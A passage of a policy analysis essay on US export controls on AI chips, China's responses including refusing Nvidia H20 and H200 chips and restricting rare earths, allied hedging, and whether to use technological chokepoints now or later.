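A country short of chips can also find ways to get the same result from less compute. The best-known example is the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule to control the global spread of advanced AI chips, and a week later DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones at reasoning. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) describe American policy swinging from extreme confidence to self-doubt within that week.

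DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It reported training V3 for just under two months on 2,048 H800s, a total of 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Three techniques explain much of the difference.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. Each step therefore takes far less arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips could keep computing while data moved between them, which helped make up for the slower connections Nvidia had given the H800 to satisfy the American rules.

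The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for DeepSeek-V3's training run. It leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the price of buying the hardware.

DeepSeek showed that controls on chips can't hold back progress in algorithms, but it is a poor example of doing without American chips, because it used an American processor that China could buy legally for about a year. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

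Chinese AI companies were still short of compute after R1. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes this shortage holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry. Using compute more efficiently probably helps most in matching an existing model. It therefore weakens controls meant to keep a particular ability out of China more than those meant to preserve an American lead, since the leader can use the same efficiency gains to build a better model.

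### Why Beijing turned down American chips

Refusal means a government stops its own firms from buying what the controlling state is willing to sell. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the chip, citing American lawmakers' proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, but Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying it.

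The Trump administration offered China a better chip that December, the H200. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product, but Institute for Progress found that, as of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of graphics processors mainly used chips from the same generation.

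Beijing let in only some of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed. The first deliveries arrived in August 2026, and companies had to keep most of the licensed chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

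The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to match with Nvidia's accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the third quarter, enough for about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales and had stepped down the week before, so American politics may have contributed to the decision as well as Beijing's limits.

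Suspicion of built-in controls probably explains only part of China's refusal. AsiaOne cites a report that officials would allow limited purchases of H200s for training models but wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running them. A government that mainly feared sabotage would have little reason to exempt training, which is how its leading labs build their best models. The policy makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese chipmakers where their products are good enough. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave Beijing another reason to refuse when he said publicly in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

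Beijing is acting much as Clayton and colleagues' model predicts a government will act before it faces a demand. It accepts some inefficiency now so that its own industry can grow. Each order that goes to Huawei instead of Nvidia lets SMIC learn from making more wafers. Chinese labs bear much of the burden, since they have to train with fewer chips than their American competitors.

### Why Nvidia's falling share says little about dependence

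News reports often say Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 95% before the controls to 55% in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the 95% figure from memory in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The 55% figure is IDC's, based on about 2.2 million Nvidia cards out of 4 million. Nvidia clearly dominated the market, but the size of the drop depends on comparing Huang's recollection with a research firm's count.

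IDC put Nvidia's share of China's data-center AI chip market at 34% in the first half of 2026, on shipments of 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier. MPAK (2026), in *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia*, cites a forecast by TrendForce, another research firm, that Nvidia and AMD together will have only 10% in 2026. The firms may be counting different products. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included restricted models such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

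Nvidia's market share in China would be a poor measure of dependence even if the count were perfect. Because Washington bans the best chips and Beijing discourages firms from buying the rest, the share is weak evidence of what customers want. Counting chips also ignores differences in speed. A Huawei 910C has about five times the peak speed of an H20, although the H20's large memory makes it much better at running models than that ratio suggests. The share also leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

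Nvidia's share in China can also rise without Chinese labs getting any closer to its best chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. That is more than all the AI chips IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026, so Nvidia's share could jump if IDC includes them when they arrive.

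The price of restricted chips is a better guide to whether China still needs them. If a buyer pays 3 million yuan on China's unofficial market for a server that costs 2 million in Singapore, it prefers paying a 50% premium to using a Chinese chip. A falling premium would suggest that substitutes were improving, as long as smuggling hadn't become easier. In Epoch's cases through 2025, chips could resell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase suggests that China still needs Nvidia, though a worldwide memory shortage could account for part of it.

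At 6 million yuan, the server costs 750,000 yuan per H200. Huawei's announced specifications give the 950DT about half the H200's 8-bit speed, so it would take two, costing roughly 500,000 yuan, to match one H200. On these figures, Chinese buyers pay up to 50% more for the same computing power from Nvidia. The real premium is lower, since the server price includes other equipment and the 950DT price doesn't.

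About two-thirds of the Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's table comes from chips that were imported legally, smuggled or rented abroad, nearly all of them American designs. Chinese firms therefore depend more on American chips than Nvidia's 34% share of recent shipments suggests. Of this compute, they could lose only the rented part immediately.

The gap in total compute is more useful for judging how far export controls have denied China chips. ChinaTalk puts Chinese firms' compute at about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that leading designers had produced. But the gap can widen just because American companies spend more on data centres, so analysts should also look at the premium Chinese buyers pay for chips. When the gap is large, a low premium would suggest that Chinese firms lacked money or customers, while a high one, which is closer to the situation in 2026, suggests that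 they lacked chips.

### Whether the controls sped China up

Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium's *Recursive Self-Denial* contrasts this with the view of Anthropic and many China hawks, who want to protect the American lead in compute while it lasts. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* was already sceptical of the controls in January 2023, arguing that semiconductors show how hard it is to weaponize supply chains.

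China was trying to build its own chip industry well before export controls cut off its access to Nvidia's best products, so the controls can't have caused that effort. It created a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. Huawei launched its first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, in 2019, though TSMC made it.

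American export controls changed who bought Chinese chips. As long as Alibaba could buy any processor it liked, Huawei had to compete with Nvidia on quality. After 2022, Chinese chipmakers had customers with few other choices, who paid for improvements and reported faults. The growth in Huawei's shipments fits this account. But local governments were also telling data centres to buy Chinese chips, and they might have done so without the American controls.

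The evidence that controls held China back is strongest in manufacturing. TSMC made Huawei's leading phone processor in 2020 on its 5-nanometre process. SMIC made the 2023 successor at 7 nanometres, a generation behind. TechInsights had identified a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in July 2022, before the October controls. TSMC had moved from 7 nanometres to 5 in about two years, but according to Rhodium, SMIC still couldn't go much further in 2026 without a heavy loss of yield.

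There is a similar gap in training. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with official encouragement, had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. Chinese chips were evidently a better substitute for running models than for training them.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as a single policy. A ban on selling finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits how many chips they can make. Together, the two bans seem to have left China with a chip industry that has more money but produces less than it would have without them. If SMIC and CXMT overcome their production problems, the extra money and experience could matter more than the delay.

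Beijing's refusal of the H20 and H200 bears on Huang's argument because it shows that by 2025, offering American chips was no longer enough to keep China dependent. The Chinese government wouldn't allow unlimited purchases. It might have allowed them in 2022 if Washington hadn't already shown, with ZTE and Huawei, that the United States could cut off a Chinese company's supplies.

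## Retaliation by targets and hedging by allies

Chinese firms got around American chip controls in several ways, and in 2025 the Chinese government found something it could withhold in return. Escaping a hub reduces what a country loses if it is excluded. Finding a hub of its own may not reduce that loss, but it lets the country retaliate against the state that excludes it. Clayton and colleagues' model assumes that the controlling state loses nothing by carrying out a threat, which is badly wrong when the target can retaliate in this way.

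Escaping a chokepoint is slow, but the results tend to last. Russia's trade in yuan will continue even if the United States objects to it on new grounds. Controlling a hub of its own protects a target immediately, but only while the other side lacks substitutes. It also doesn't supply what the target is missing. China can't turn its rare earths into advanced AI chips, so it has to offer to keep selling them in exchange for access to the chips. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz similarly hurt other countries but didn't reconnect any Iranian banks.

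### Rare earths in 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. These include dysprosium and terbium, which Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls critical for the magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. The rule applied to buyers in every country, and officials decided each application separately.

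Chinese officials approved few applications to export magnets at first. In May, China exported 74% fewer magnets than a year earlier, and 93% fewer to the United States. Ford shut a factory in Chicago for about a week, Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car in Japan, and several European parts suppliers closed production lines. Magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost, but carmakers can't sell cars without the steering motors that use them.

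The licences also had a panopticon effect, because foreign manufacturers that wanted magnets had to tell the Chinese government how they used them. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials were asking applicants for production details and confidential customer lists.

The two governments went through two rounds of escalation and retreat that year.

| 2025 | American step | Chinese step |
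|---|---|---|
| April | Raises tariffs on China to 145% | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May | After a tariff truce, restricts chip design software and jet engine parts | Grants licences slowly |
| June and July | Lifts those restrictions and agrees to license Nvidia's H20 | Speeds up licences for magnets |
| September and October | Extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | Adds five rare earths and claims authority over foreign-made goods |
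| November | Suspends the subsidiary rule and cuts one tariff from 20% to 10% | Suspends the October controls for a year |

American officials had usually presented chip controls as a national security matter that wasn't open to bargaining, but Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, note that Washington reportedly allowed sales of the H20 and of design software in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. They argue that such trades compromise the aim of weakening a rival's military. The H20 was a fairly slow chip, though, and the United States kept its ban on Nvidia's best products.

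The second round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced its broadest controls yet, which for the first time covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A Japanese company, for example, would have needed Beijing's permission to ship a magnet to Germany if controlled Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1% of the magnet's value. The usual American threshold for controlled American content in foreign goods is 25%.

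These rules resembled the foreign direct product rule, and they covered part of the AI supply chain. Beijing said it would review case by case rare earths meant for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. Chinese inspectors couldn't have checked a factory in South Korea or Taiwan without local help, but Beijing could have stopped supplying a factory that refused to cooperate. We don't know how well this would have worked, because China suspended the rules before the main provision on foreign-made goods was due to start in December.

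### Where the truce stands

On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended the suspension for two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate pause on curbs on sales of certain other minerals and dual-use materials to the United States now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

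The pause never covered the April 2025 licensing rules, so exporters still need case-by-case approval for dysprosium, terbium and five other rare earths. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A former Chinese foreign ministry official told its reporters that China has learned to fulfil its promises gradually, so that it keeps some leverage if Washington turns tougher.

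Prices suggest that the metals are still hard to replace. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) reports that a kilogram of high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 in North America on 17 November and about $9 in China. Jet engine coatings contain yttrium, and chipmakers use it to protect the inside of machines that etch silicon with plasma. A shortage could therefore slow chip production even in countries with ready access to American technology.

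Japan has been more exposed than the United States. TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (2026) reported in July that Beijing had tightened controls in response to American tariffs and to remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. By October, Japanese officials were asking Washington to help persuade Beijing to ease the controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japanese officials and traders warned that shortages could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months.

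The United States is paying for alternatives to Chinese supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials, which runs a mine and refinery in California, at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for two of the main metals used in magnets. If the market price is $80, the government pays the other $30. This protects the company if China floods the market to drive it out of business, and it gives lenders a price to plan around. MP Materials received $8.1 million under the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. But the investment firm Sprott warns that secure supply also requires refineries and magnet factories, which take time to build even when prices are high.

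### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

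The draft gives China far less power than its hold on rare earths does. Chinese companies are far from having a near-monopoly on AI models, so a foreign customer who lost access to a Chinese model could switch to an American supplier. Beijing also cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

In the short run, Beijing mostly gains information. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, so officials will learn who is buying before they decide whom to refuse. A draft is also useful in trade talks, since Beijing could soften it in exchange for concessions without giving up any revenue.

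### American methods in Chinese hands

Farrell and Newman think the balance changed in June 2025, when Washington announced its framework deal with China over magnets and chip software. In "The Weaponized World Economy", published in *Foreign Affairs* that summer, they call the deal the true beginning of the age of weaponized interdependence. They argue that the United States now faces the methods it "eagerly" used on others. They also think Washington was depleting the expertise it needed for such contests while China was building up its own.

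Farrell and Newman's 2019 theory helps explain why China could restrict rare earth exports selectively in 2025 and not earlier. China already dominated rare earths in 2010, when it held back shipments to Japan, but it denied having an embargo and had few ways to target one at particular buyers. In 2020 it adopted an export control law that let officials require licences, ask about the final user and claim authority over conduct abroad. By 2025 the commerce ministry could approve exports to a carmaker and refuse them to an arms manufacturer. China had acquired the laws and agencies that Farrell and Newman say a state needs to exploit a hub.

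China has learned to use American-style controls on goods, but it has no comparable position in finance, so it still can't penalize foreign banks the way the US Treasury can.

Mutual vulnerability might discourage both sides from starting a fight, since each can close the other's factories. The truces fit this idea, as both governments backed down within weeks of their most drastic steps. Beijing had also vowed to retaliate against curbs like the American remote-access rule, but it extended the mineral pause in late November 2026, just after that rule took effect.

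Vulnerability didn't prevent escalation, and in 2025 it sometimes seemed to speed it up. After China saw that licences could win concessions, it used them again in October. The American subsidiary rule appeared weeks before a planned summit, and Beijing treated it as a breach of the truce. Several agencies issue export controls on their own timetables, so a rule that one government regards as closing a loophole can easily look like a deliberate provocation to the other.

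Slow licensing adds to the danger because an applicant who waits four months instead of one can't tell whether the delay is punishment or paperwork. Both governments can therefore keep hurting each other a little without openly ending the truce. So far, mutual vulnerability seems to have limited the severity of their measures more than the frequency. Washington's new chip rule, for example, took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

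### Why allies could do more damage than rivals

China's magnet licences stopped production lines in Japan and Europe as well as in the United States. American chip controls hurt the same allies when their companies lose Chinese customers. Drezner argues that the United States is most likely to lose a hub if its allies defect, because they already hold the alternatives or could build them.

Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States would lose most of its financial power over the average country if its allies refused to cooperate, even if no one turned to China for financial services. In AI compute, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan already make equipment and parts that China is still trying to develop.

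Allies also have the most to lose, because their companies do so much business in the United States. That is largely why European firms avoided INSTEX. Drezner's argument is therefore more convincing about what allies could do than about whether they will do it.

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in July and September 2023. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with American threats in the background. Chinese firms stockpiled machines in the months between the American and allied restrictions. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, though some of the increase came from older orders that ASML filled when other customers delayed theirs.

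Even now the allies do less than Washington wants. Japan's rules avoid naming China, and the government balked at adding chemicals to them, because Japan sells China large amounts. South Korean companies follow the American rules, but Lind and Mastanduno found that Seoul had passed none of its own. The United States gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their factories in China, accepting a weaker embargo to keep its partners cooperating.

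Beijing can also punish an ally directly. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, saying it feared the company would move technology out of Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers from Germany to Mexico began to run short. The Dutch suspended their order in November but kept their controls on lithography.

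These responses fall short of defection. A less visible risk is that foreign companies will design American parts out of their products to escape American rules. Lind and Mastanduno cite commercial satellites, where strict American controls encouraged foreign manufacturers to do this and the American share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. European makers were improving then anyway, so the controls may not explain the whole fall. ASML would find it harder than a satellite maker to replace American parts, because the light source in its best machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego.

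### Ranking allies as customers

In its last week, the Biden administration made its most ambitious attempt to sort countries by trust. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. A closed model's weights are the numbers its developer keeps private, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

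Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country was limited to 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, unless a buyer or its government made a special arrangement with Washington. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were among the eighteen. Poland was excluded even though it spends a larger share of its income on defence than any other NATO member.

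Companies didn't have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That is roughly Drezner's worry, though Nvidia had also lobbied hard against the limits. Because the government never enforced the rule, we can't know whether Poland or Portugal would have bought Chinese chips instead.

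The November 2026 rule that formally abolished it created a much shorter list. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to the countries on it, which are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The department issued the rule without asking for comments first. It said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and Stan lists import restrictions and Entity List designations among the possible penalties.

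The exemption for companies with American headquarters gives them a commercial advantage. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to import the same chips that Microsoft can install nearby without one. If licences are slow, customers in these countries will probably rent more from American companies, which would make them more dependent on the United States and give their governments a reason to resent it.

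Malaysia had already tried to cooperate. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the statement within a day or so. That July it began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. It still ended up on the list, and other governments may take note of that when Washington next asks them to police their own exporters.

Singapore's first response was conciliatory. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that its government was discussing the details with American officials and said it didn't condone companies using Singapore to break other countries' laws. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. Southeast Asian countries have land, electricity and customers, but none makes a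 rival to Nvidia's chips, and Huawei has none to spare for them. For now, they are less able to weaken the American hub than the Netherlands or South Korea would be.

### The withdrawal of two models

In June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to AI models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of its new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

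This excluded allies more immediately than a chip ban would. A country that can't buy new chips still has its old ones, but a company in Paris or Seoul that had built its work around these models needed a replacement for 19 days. It could switch much faster than a chip buyer could, but its closest substitutes were other American models, which the same department could also restrict.

The order doesn't seem to have been aimed at allies, but that may be little comfort to allied customers who lose a service by accident. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, offer some protection because their makers can't switch off the copies. The best of these models are Chinese. Leverage over models could therefore erode faster than leverage over chips, because a customer can switch on its own without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

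European leaders especially often talk about "digital sovereignty", so government spending is better evidence of hedging than official statements. Governments were already spending heavily before June 2026. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, and Germany opened JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, that September. Swiss universities released Apertus, an open language model they had trained on a national supercomputer. South Korea picked five teams to build Korean models and arranged for public bodies and companies to get more than 260,000 chips.

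JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, Isambard-AI has 5,448, and Apertus and the Korean projects use Nvidia chips too. A European researcher with time on JUPITER no longer depends on Amazon or Microsoft, and Washington can't stop the machine by closing an account. But JUPITER's successor will need an American export licence, or at least no American ban. These governments have hedged against losing rented chips and hosted models, but they are buying more from Nvidia, the most dominant supplier under American law.

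Japan has gone further upstream and promised more than 1.7 trillion yen (over $10 billion) to Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus uses IBM's technology and ASML's machines, so it reduces Japan's dependence on Taiwan more than on the United States.

The withdrawal can't have caused these projects, since they all began before it. A large data centre usually takes a couple of years to plan and build, so any effect of those 19 days would appear first in budgets and contracts. Ordering more chips from Nvidia would suggest that a government fears losing access to American models, while funding a rival chip would suggest a deeper loss of trust.

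### Lessons from the Cold War embargo

The United States has tried before to keep its allies committed to a long technology embargo. From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met in Paris to decide what its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from CoCom.

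The list of goods banned under export controls tends to grow. CoCom began with military technology, but its list expanded because civilian computers also help armies and because American politicians used the controls to punish Moscow for unrelated acts, such as putting dissidents on trial. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on controls on personal computers that were sold in shops everywhere. Biden's advisers similarly promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but the administration widened the controls in 2023 and 2024. A longer list costs allies more sales and gives officials more licences to check.

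The embargo also leaked. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB officers were working to steal Western technology. The Pentagon calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because its factories made poor use of the technology they obtained. Managers who had to meet a production quota had little reason to try a new process. Chinese firms face competition and are much better at absorbing technology, so a leak should help China more than it helped the Soviet Union.

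After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in allied European countries from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, even with equipment made in Europe. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. The EU's similar instruction over Iran in 2018 achieved much less, because by then the US Treasury could threaten companies' access to dollars.

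Lind and Mastanduno expect the China controls to be harder to sustain than those on the Soviet bloc. Trade with the bloc never exceeded about 10% of the members' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate, as it has with rare earths. The Netherlands doesn't fear a Chinese invasion as it once feared a Soviet one.

The comparison has limits. CoCom covered thousands of products that many firms could make, while only one company, ASML, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Most of the evasion that Lind and Mastanduno describe in China involves chips, which are small, whereas ASML's best machines weigh more than 100 tonnes and need regular visits from its engineers. No ally has defied Washington over these machines as openly as Europe did over the pipeline.

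Supporters of compute controls could also read the history more favourably. A lead of 4–6 years in microelectronics disappointed the Pentagon, but the same lead in AI would be enormous. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that CoCom deserves much of the credit for that lead, and no one can know how large it would have been without CoCom. Still, they accept that well-coordinated controls plausibly slowed the Soviets, and that chokepoints work best before a target has had time to adapt.

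The export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein want a successor to CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno oppose one, because a formal body would make countries like South Korea choose sides in public, and some might decline to join. But their own account of Chinese stockpiling shows the drawback of having no body at all. When the United States imposes controls 11 months before the Netherlands does, buyers can stockpile in the meantime. Governments could at least agree in private on a common starting date, and they wouldn't need a treaty for that, since CoCom itself operated without one.

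## Whether to use a chokepoint now or hold it in reserve

If chokepoints work best before a target has adapted, a state has a reason to use them early. But targets adapt partly because someone has used a chokepoint, which is a reason to wait. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied the same problem in espionage. A government that has broken an enemy's code can act on what it reads now and risk the enemy changing the code, or wait for a more important battle.

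Whether to use a chokepoint now or hold it in reserve depends first on what the state wants. Fishman gives the example of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If Washington wants to deter an invasion, he argues, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and save the threat to cut it off until Xi is deciding whether to invade. If Washington instead wants to weaken China so that an invasion is less likely to succeed, it should withhold the technology now, because cutting off chips after a war has begun does little unless the war is long.

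### The argument for holding back

The case for restraint rests on four claims about what happens when a state uses a chokepoint:

1. Use shows the target, and everyone watching, how dependent they are.
2. They then invest in substitutes.
3. The substitutes become good enough, soon enough, to reduce the state's leverage.
4. They wouldn't have built the substitutes if the state had held back.

If any of these is false, holding back preserves much less than its supporters hope.

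Dependence on dollars or chips, unlike a broken code, is rarely a secret, so using a chokepoint mostly reveals that the controlling state is willing to act. China's central bank announced its payment system, CIPS, in April 2012. The American sanctions on Russia in 2014, to which Fishman traces the system, may have hurried it along by showing Beijing what might one day happen to China, but they can't have inspired it. Companies probably learn more from such episodes than governments do. A firm that has bought from Nvidia for years without trouble has little reason to think about export law until a competitor loses its supply.

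Targets usually invest in ways around a chokepoint. Fishman notes that a prestigious Russian university now offers a master's degree in sanctions evasion. Bystanders are less predictable. In the three years after the G7 froze Russia's reserves, the dollar's share of international payments rose, while the shares of the euro, the pound and the yen fell. Fishman's explanation is that those currencies had come to look as risky as the dollar. If he is right, users have fewer alternatives when countries act together, though they can still buy gold.

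Substitutes often take much longer to develop than people expect. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) cited China's 2010 rare-earth embargo against Japan as an example of a weapon used too early. China had 97% of world exports, and Japan released a detained Chinese fishing captain within three days of the cut-off. Axelrod and Iliev thought China could no longer coerce anyone this way, because importers had begun investing in other sources. China's 2025 restrictions proved them wrong, because importers hadn't invested nearly enough.

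Chips look similar so far. Feith told Congress in *AI American Dream* that Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chips could widen to 17 times by 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an analysis in which Huawei's total computing output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Supporters of the controls use both forecasts to make their case, and a forecast for 2027 is weak evidence about 2032.

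A substitute doesn't have to be as good as the original. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union trailed in technology for decades and was still a dangerous military rival. In finance, a substitute may be able to fall even further short. Fishman sees CIPS as an insurance policy that China could expand quickly in a crisis, and it would only have to keep essential trade going. China can't insure itself against a chip cut-off in the same way, because a factory that can't make enough good chips today won't suddenly be able to in an emergency.

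The claim that targets build substitutes only because they are threatened is weakest for Chinese chips. China's industrial policy came before the American controls, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that American restraint now wouldn't reverse it. The claim is more plausible for a European cloud customer or a Gulf bank, which would have little reason to pay for a worse service unless its access to the current one were threatened. Restraint therefore makes more sense as a way to avoid alarming the dollar's ordinary users than as a way to stop China from making chips.

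### The argument for early use

A chokepoint can lose leverage even when no one uses it. Rival suppliers improve, and a government that expects to be cut off may prepare in advance, as in Clayton and colleagues' model. A state that waits ten years to act may have little leverage left.

Fishman also warns against tightening restrictions step by step, because the target uses each mild measure to prepare for the next. The American chip controls followed this pattern, since the 2022 rules left Chinese firms a year to buy A800s and H800s. If a state uses a chokepoint to keep technology from a rival, a sudden and fairly complete cut-off should work better than a gradual one.

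Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI, is a further argument for using an AI chokepoint now. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. If better AI speeds up research, a lab that is slightly ahead can use its lead to get further ahead, and a few years of extra compute now could matter more than the same advantage in the 2030s.

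Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* makes the case for acting now with two scenarios. In one, the United States and its allies tighten controls on compute and stop Chinese labs from copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They may then be able to lock in a lead of 12–24 months by 2028. In the other, they take no further action or loosen the controls, and China stays close behind. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the labs it wants to restrict, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the opposite one.

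*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't split every problem into pieces and work on them all at once. At that rate, work that takes the American lab a year would take the Chinese lab about 23 months. These figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If that holds more generally, doubling the compute advantage to 7 times would make the American lab's research about 2.7 times as fast, so tighter controls would help, but the gain in speed would be much smaller than the gain in compute advantage. Distillation would reduce the benefit further, because copying results is quicker than discovering them.

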